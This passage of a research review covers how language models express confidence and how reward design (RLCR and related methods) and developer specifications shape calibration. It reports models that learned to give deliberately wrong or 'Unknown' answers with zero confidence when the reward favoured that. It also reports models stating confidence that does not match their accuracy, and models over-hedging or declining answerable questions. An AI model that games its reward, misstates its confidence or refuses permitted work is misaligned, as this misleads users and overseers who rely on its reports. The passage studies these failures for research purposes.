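| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence divided by the mean. In GPT-5, the confidence behind a phrase was fairly stable within one dataset but off by 26 points on average when Liu and Cohan applied it to another. A phrase tended to stand for more confidence on easier datasets, where GPT-5 was more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on other datasets was small, but this is easy to achieve because its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence.

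The high rank correlations in the last column depend heavily on sentences without any hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate category. Without that category, the correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether this model hedges at all is therefore a fairly consistent indicator of its confidence, much more so than whether it chooses "possibly" or "likely".

Reasoning models are not clearly better at expressing their confidence faithfully. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the wording of individual reasoning steps in seven models, including matched pairs with and without reasoning training. Reasoning training alone did not make the wording more faithful, and prompts that help ordinary chat models mostly did not help.

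Conclusions about a particular model depend heavily on how the researchers measured its internal confidence. For the reasoning model QwQ 32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.82 when measured from hidden activations and token probabilities, 0.61 from token probabilities alone, and 0.70 from repeated sampling. The measure based on token probabilities alone is the concentration score that Li and colleagues used, divided by 8 and capped at 1. Comparing it with a reader's estimate makes sense only if that scale is right.

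### What readers infer

Even faithful wording helps only if readers interpret it as intended. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. They call the difference the *calibration gap*. For example, if a model's confidence in an answer is 60% and readers put the chance that it is right at 85%, the gap is 25 points. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right.

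Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem for any method that changes only the hedge, because a long, detailed argument can offset a cautious opening. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the calibration gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

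Readers respond strongly to the exact phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

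Nearly all the figures are multiples of 4%, so each probably rests on about 25 decisions, and small differences between neighbouring phrases mean little. But the range is very wide. A model that switches between "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm pretty confident" for no good reason could change how many people rely on it by about 30 percentage points.

### Hedging too much

Models can also hedge too much. If a model adds "I could be wrong" to every answer, the phrase does not help anyone decide which answers to check. InstructGPT's long, hedging replies to simple questions were an early example. A newer one is QwQ 32B, whose reasoning sounded less certain than its sampling confidence warranted on all five benchmarks in Gani and colleagues' results. The difference was largest on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, where average decisiveness was 0.54 and average sampling confidence was 0.81.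 People often hedge while they are still working something out, so doubt in the middle of the reasoning may be less of a fault than doubt in the final answer.

Even when a model hedges selectively, its hedges can be only weakly related to whether its answers are right. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers taught GPT-3 to add a hedge when the probability of its top token was low. Its answers were right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without one. When they taught it to add expressions of certainty instead, its answers were right 79% of the time with or without them.

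Such weak signals can do harm when readers trust them. If people reacted to GPT-3's hedges as they did to "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they would rely on 4 of every 100 hedged answers and disregard the other 96. About 71 of those 96 would be right.

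## Training models to report calibrated confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores stated confidence, so a model that trains on it has no reason to write an honest percentage. A proper scoring rule in the reward can supply that reason. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score and call their method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what could be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

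$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If the model states 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If it states 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals its chance of success *p*. If *p* is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40.

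If a model honestly reports its chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*. If one candidate answer is 70% likely to be right and another 20%, their expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.04, so the model still does best by giving the likelier one. This depends on the reward for correctness. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

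Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic loss can bring the problem back even with the reward for correctness in place. The logarithmic loss is also proper, but it has no upper limit, and it is large whenever the model is honestly unsure:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier penalty | Expected reward with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 |
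| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model earns more reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw this in an artificial task that involved guessing the next draw from a distribution after seeing at most five draws. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On ordinary questions, the penalty didn't have this effect, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%).

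Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find deliberate errors on realistic datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In one version of HotpotQA, they removed two source paragraphs at random, which sometimes took away needed facts. They also tried a Brier penalty of double weight, which makes a deliberate error the best choice below a 50% chance of success:

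| Reward | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs: easy / medium / hard | DeepMath (mathematics): easy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier penalty of double weight | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% |

The relative loss of accuracy was greatest on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Near the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. On another set of mathematics problems, however, even the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy by less than 6 points, so models do not always learn to fail when training gives them an incentive to.

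Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this incentive with a proper scoring rule, which is that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. RLCR meets the condition because a right answer always earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. The logarithmic version breaks it at 20% confidence, where a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and a wrong one earns ln 0.8 = −0.22. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about 0.19 limits the violation to confidence values below 0.5%, and accuracy stayed normal at that weight.

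The same proof connects RLCR to the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine scoring a question at every confidence threshold *t*, where the model answers at thresholds below its stated confidence *q* and abstains at the rest. If each threshold has the weight 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns −*q*², exactly as in RLCR. A model trained this way therefore learns one number that serves users with different tolerances for error.

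### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on either HotpotQA or mathematics. For HotpotQA, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would meet many questions it could not answer reliably. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to predict whether each answer was right:

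| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Training domain: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other domains: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
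| The same, with a second model | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 | 52.5% / 0.33 / 0.55 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims complete certainty has an ECE of 0.37, and the RLVR model behaved almost this way. It had not been trained to state its confidence, because the researchers asked for the number only at test time. Part of RLCR's advantage therefore comes from training the model to state its confidence at all.

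To separate the effect of the reward from that of the written discussion of uncertainty, the researchers added or removed the discussion at test time. Adding it to the RLVR model lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 to 113 tokens. Most of the improvement thus came from the reward. For choosing among answers, a vote weighted by stated confidence also beat an ordinary majority vote on average over seven datasets.

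How much RLCR improved calibration depended on the model. On HotpotQA, Olmo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3 8B had 0.36 and 0.23. Both models reached an AUROC of only 0.58, so their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) lowered expected calibration error outside mathematics from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%. The fine-tuning used 500 mathematics solutions for which DeepSeek-R1 had written specific discussions of uncertainty. Afterward, the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

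### Rewards that lean towards doubt or certainty

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used a scoring rule as a reward before Damani and colleagues did. It trains only the stated confidence, using a capped logarithmic loss, and leaves the answers to earlier training. This should prevent deliberate errors if the training doesn't change the answers. However, when Yu and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B, the model declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions. A reward for calibration alone favours such refusals whenever training can also change the answer.

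Even when honesty is the best policy, a reward can punish errors in one direction more than in the other. This matters because a trained model never matches the true probability exactly. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that are all highest for an honest report but differ in what they charge for a dishonest one. Suppose the true chance of success is 70%. Their formulas give these losses of expected reward:

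| Reward | Cost of stating 50% | Cost of stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.047 | 0.130 |

In tests on models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more confident models. A developer of a medical application could therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence heavily. But the hybrid reward, which should give models no incentive to fail, also reduced Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy from training for correctness alone, which overlooks this case.

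The reward in Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, leans towards doubt in a less obvious way. The model states a confidence *r* in its reasoning as well as *q* in its answer. RL-ARC adds two penalties to the RLCR reward: λ(*q* − *r*)² when the answer is right and μ*r*² when it is wrong. The aim is to stop a model from trusting an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. But if the model knows only that its answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the two weights are equal, the best confidence to state is

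$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}.$$

With λ = 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 63%, so the combined reward is no longer proper. The results are consistent with this incentive to understate confidence. Outside mathematics, RL-ARC lowered Qwen2.5 7B's ECE to 0.16, from 0.20 with RLCR, but left AUROC at 0.54, as a general reduction in confidence would in an overconfident model. In Qwen3 8B, however, AUROC also improved slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, while ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

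### Confidence that stays on a few values

A model can learn from a reward only by trying the behaviour that earns it. Because reasoning models seldom state low confidence, as Wang and colleagues found, reinforcement learning rarely tests low values. In a simplified model of the training, the push on each confidence value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where π*ᵢ* is the probability of stating that value, *uᵢ* is its expected reward and *ū* is the average reward. Suppose the honest figure is 60%, but the model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 60% in the other. The push towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

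When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its average accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. To address this, they added *CalibSFT*, a stage of supervised fine-tuning that spreads out the confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 answers that are right and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the targets still average 40%.

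The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore drew an equal number of training examples for each target value. They also excluded the reasoning and answers of wrong responses from the loss, so that the model would learn to express doubt about its errors without learning to repeat them.

| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
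|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% / 0.344 / 0.719 | 45.4% / 0.469 / 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% / 0.142 / 0.799 | 46.4% / 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% / 0.145 / 0.824 | 44.0% / 0.312 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.086 / 0.863 | 45.7% / 0.182 / 0.713 |

The combination also beat reinforcement learning alone with four other methods, including *Rewarding Doubt*. Wang and colleagues say that RLCR without CalibSFT failed to improve discrimination during training, but AUROC on their mathematics tests was clearly higher after RLCR than before it, so a narrow starting range evidently slows this learning without preventing it. On other tasks, CalibSFT alone lowered both ECE and AUROC, which means the model became more cautious but its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well.

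### What the number should describe

Before a model reasons, its confidence can only describe its chance of solving the question, but afterwards it can describe a particular answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for its confidence at both points and trains each report on a different target. If five of eight attempts at a question are right, the target before reasoning is 62.5% for all eight attempts. The target after reasoning is 100% for the five right answers and 0% for the three wrong ones.

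They compared this method with RLCR and simplified versions of other methods, using two Cohere models with 7 and 30 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics. The ECE values below are for the confidence after reasoning:

| Test | 7B: RLCR / CALIBER | 30B: RLCR / CALIBER |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 / 0.028 | 0.029 / 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.149 / 0.093 | 0.130 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 / 0.082 | 0.144 / 0.111 |
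| SimpleQA | 0.546 / 0.296 | 0.437 / 0.399 |

The advantage in mathematics may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same questions used for the final result. On the other three tests, which this does not affect, swapping the two targets raised ECE in both models, which supports the idea that each number needs its own target. In mathematics, though, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped (0.024).

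The model revises its estimate only a little after reasoning. Outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by 5 points on average when it had answered correctly and lowered it by 3.6 when it had not. The first estimate also had to be trained alone at first. Otherwise, the model ended up using only a handful of values for it, because the reward for this estimate varied much less between attempts than the other rewards did.

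Measuring how much a model's answers vary is another way to get a more informative target than 0% or 100%. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. Using questions with known answers, they converted this spread into a probability of error, then rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for stating a similar probability. The reward is based on the plain distance between the stated probability and the target. Because the target is already a probability, the model earns the most reward by matching it. If the target were a single right-or-wrong outcome, the same reward would encourage the model to exaggerate.

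On trivia questions, this method gave an ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the ECEs were 0.032 and 0.333. The AUROCs on GSM8K were almost identical (0.667 and 0.669), so the large improvement in ECE there came from a better overall level of confidence, not from better recognition of errors. The evidence for this improvement comes from one model.

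Yu and colleagues avoid stated numbers because they found that a model trained with RLCR may attach different percentages to the same answer. Their method, *calibration with semantic reward* (CSR), trains sampling confidence directly. It adds a bonus to the usual reward for correctness. The bonus is larger for a right answer when more of the other samples share its meaning, and for a wrong answer when fewer do. Suppose eight answers to a question about Australia's capital include three for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Each Canberra answer agrees with two of the other seven samples and gets a bonus of 2/7 ≈ 0.29. Each Sydney answer agrees with three and gets 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57, while the Melbourne answer gets 1. Training on the bonus alone would favour wrong answers that differ from one another, and in one such test accuracy fell to about 3%. Adding the reward for correctness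 raises each Canberra answer's total to 1.29, above the totals for Sydney and Melbourne.

| Average over four sets of factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE / AUROC | Qwen2.5 7B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, agreement among samples | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, stated confidence | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 |
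| CSR, agreement among samples | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 |

Some of CSR's lead comes from how it measures confidence. Even before any training, agreement among 16 samples ranked answers better than RLCR's stated number. The improvement over the untrained model is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is still large. But CSR requires 16 samples per question, plus up to 120 checks of whether two answers match in meaning, done by another model or a simpler text-matching rule. Yu and colleagues tested only short answers, where agreement is relatively easy to judge.

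### Long answers

A single confidence percentage gives little information about a biography with twenty factual claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about a request, break its answer into single claims, and state its confidence in each. An automatic checker then compared the claims with evidence from web searches.

The first attempt used a reward like RLCR's, added up over all claims. After training, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 90%, whether the claims were right or wrong. One reason is that training made most claims correct, so high confidence was rarely penalized. Another is that the algorithm compares whole answers. Two sampled answers contain different claims, and differences in how many are true affect the reward more than well-chosen confidences do.

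Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence separately, with DPO. Both answers in each pair made the same claims, but another model had corrected the confidences in the preferred answer to match the checker's verdicts. A final stage of reinforcement learning gave a reward of 0.4 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one, and excluded the tokens that express confidence from the updates. Including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, so this reward is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalty at a threshold of 0.6. An application can also drop claims below a chosen confidence level before the model writes the final text.

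| Training on FactBench-style requests | Share of claims that are true | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| One combined reward (best version) | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Confidence training with DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| The same, then training for true claims | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

On FactBench, confidence training with DPO improved discrimination but left ECE almost unchanged and made the Brier score slightly worse. It helped calibration much more on biographies, where it lowered ECE from 0.438 to 0.195. The final model's ECE on biographies was 0.189, still worse than the original model's 0.124, although the share of true claims had risen from 45.7% to 65.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the original model's ECE comes from token probabilities and the final model's from stated numbers. Still, percentages that are off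 by 19 points on average could mislead a reader who takes them literally.

### Rewarding what a listener believes

Two papers from 2024 reward a model for the effect of its text on a reader, rather than for a number as in the methods so far. In *LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, one model answers a trivia question and a second model, the listener, judges from the wording whether to accept the answer. The preferred answers for DPO are right ones that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects. The first model learns to sound sure when it is likely to be right, and to hedge or abstain when it isn't. In a test with people, the training reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47% and left the number of right answers they accepted about the same.

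*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, by Band, Li and colleagues, applies the idea to whole paragraphs. A model writes about a topic, and a simulated reader uses the text to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the true answer, so it varies with every degree of belief, whereas LACIE's accept-or-reject decision resembles a single confidence threshold. The logarithm also does not encourage deliberate errors here, because the reward depends on the reader's belief in the true answer rather than the writer's confidence in its own answer, so a misleading paragraph can only lower the reward.

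Listener-based training comes closest to the way people use chat models, because it shapes ordinary sentences rather than a separate confidence number. Its weakness is that the listener is simulated. People react quite differently to similar phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm pretty confident", and if the listener model responded to both in the same way, the model being trained would learn to use them interchangeably.

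### From test questions to conversation

Several research groups have now trained models with RLCR, which makes it possible to see how well its effect carries over to subjects outside the training data. The figures for Finlay and colleagues are averages calculated from their results on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA:

| Model, training data and study | ECE outside the training domain: RLVR → RLCR | AUROC: RLVR → RLCR |
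|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Cohere 7B, mathematics (Finlay and colleagues) | 0.57 → 0.29 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics (Finlay and colleagues) | 0.59 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.70 |

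The results point in the same direction, which is strong evidence that the reward works and that what it teaches is not specific to one dataset. But an ECE between 0.2 and 0.3 is still large, and on unfamiliar subjects the models often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The Brier reward that Jenane and colleagues tested did not improve ECE when they moved from trivia to school mathematics. Accuracy can also fall. On GPQA, the larger Cohere model scored 60% after RLVR, 43% after RLCR and 58% with CALIBER.

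Most of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The results from the 30-billion-parameter model are encouraging, but one larger model is not enough to establish a trend. The danger of deliberate errors could also grow with ability, because a more capable model may be better at recognising when a wrong answer would be rewarded.

A harder obstacle for chat is that the methods require knowing which answers are right. Mathematics and trivia have answer keys, and a web search can verify many claims in a biography, but there is no such check for career advice or a judgement on an essay. PPO-M and PPO-C avoid answer keys by relying on a reward model, but this ties confidence to what raters like. The main alternative is to train on checkable questions and hope that calibration transfers to the rest. The tests of RLCR and its successors mostly evaluate confidence stated as a number at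 the prompt's request, so a model could pass them and still write "this will definitely work" in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked for a number.

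## What developers ask of their models and how deployed models behave

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their chat models should behave, including how the models should express doubt in ordinary conversation. When OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), it planned to use the document to guide the researchers and labelers who produce RLHF data. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. The Spec's wording can therefore affect what raters reward. OpenAI suspected that its instructions had this effect with InstructGPT, when it told labelers to reward humility.

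### Instructions about doubt

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. How clearly it does this should depend on how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. A doubtful medicine dose needs a plainer warning than an equally doubtful film release date.

OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else merges the first two outcomes and the last three. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Both sets of invented scores below follow OpenAI's order:

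| Outcome | Heavy penalty for confident errors | Light penalty for confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −0.6 |
| Best policy | Abstain below 50%, hedge from 50% to 75%, sound confident above 75% | Abstain below 37.5%, sound confident above it |

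With the light penalty, hedging is never the best choice. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a confident answer earns 0.36 on average and a hedged one 0.10. To train a model on the ranking, a developer would have to choose such numbers, and they would determine how often the model hedged.

By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in conversational language and to give percentages only when a user or developer asks. If models follow this default, most users will never see the percentages that methods such as RLCR improve. Under OpenAI's guidelines, models should say "I don't know" when they have no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when their guess has a fair chance of being wrong. Readers may not take all of these phrases as warnings. In the experiment on opening phrases described earlier, people relied 64% of the time on answers that began "I believe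 it's".

Excessive hedging is also a fault in the Spec's examples. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a string of characters that is easy for a program to calculate but hard for a language model. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should just give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe", though OpenAI considers it worse without those words. On a hard competition problem, giving a flawed solution while admitting that an assumption is doubtful is a minor issue, but answering "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

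The instruction to express uncertainty is a *guideline*, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, so context can override it even without an explicit instruction. A user who asks for one-word answers, for example, might get them without hedges. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against misleading people, which also requires the model to be forthright about its confidence. OpenAI thus gives models much more freedom to leave out a hedge than to imply confidence they don't have.

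OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An August version had already added a section on the model's capabilities and limits (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

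OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It is exploring new training methods to help them learn the five values, and plans to publish the results. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether those methods reward calibrated doubt or just cautious phrasing.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. This is a more direct demand for calibration than OpenAI's rule of thumb, since it covers every expression of confidence and not only those that should change what a user does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue.

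CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the revised Spec to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's approach of guiding a model with written principles. In the original form of this training, a language model judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. If the judging model shares the preference for confident wording that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, training could increase overconfidence even when a written principle calls for calibration.

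### Testing whether models follow the instructions

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe expected some improvement from newer models simply because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones.

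The two highest scores differ by about 12 prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking was grading its own answers when it came first. There are fewer than three prompts per clause, and most are about simple, everyday situations. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

A test that grades one response at a time also cannot measure calibration. Suppose a model writes "I think" before 100 answers. A grader might find each hedge reasonable, but whether "I think" is calibrated depends on how many of the answers are right and how readers interpret it.

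*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, similarly used language models to judge how well 16 models followed their developers' published principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, scoring 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so they too are of little use for judging how models express uncertainty. Measuring that requires many questions with known answers and a way for the model to decline to answer.

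### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built such a test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

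Another language model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while an answer that says the model doesn't know counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

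$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

On the index, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or partially correct answer earns none. Scores range from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than by the total number of answers.

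Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70%. Of the other 32 questions, it gets 0.70 × 32 ≈ 22 wrong and, if none of its answers is partially correct, abstains on the remaining 10. Its index is 68 − 22 = 46. About three quarters of the model's answers are right despite the 70% rate, because that rate covers only the 32 questions it did not answer correctly.

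The index uses Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of one half, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt doesn't define "confident". A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows the instruction at least as well as one that answers at 51%, but its expected score is lower. Abstaining on 20 questions that it had a 70% chance of getting right would lower its expected score by 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 points.

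### From late 2025 to late 2026

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have come fourth. One model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%, although even the most accurate got only 39% right. The instruction to abstain when unsure evidently had too little effect on most models.

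By the start of November 2026, the best scores were far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon an index of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 an index of 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 46. Many of the figures below are calculated from the published accuracy, index or hallucination rate, and all are rounded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Index | Hallucination rate |
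|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise and probably makes it look smaller. Models are also unlikely to have improved by memorising the questions. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private, and average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets. Developers could still have trained their models to abstain on questions like these, which would raise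 scores on both sets.

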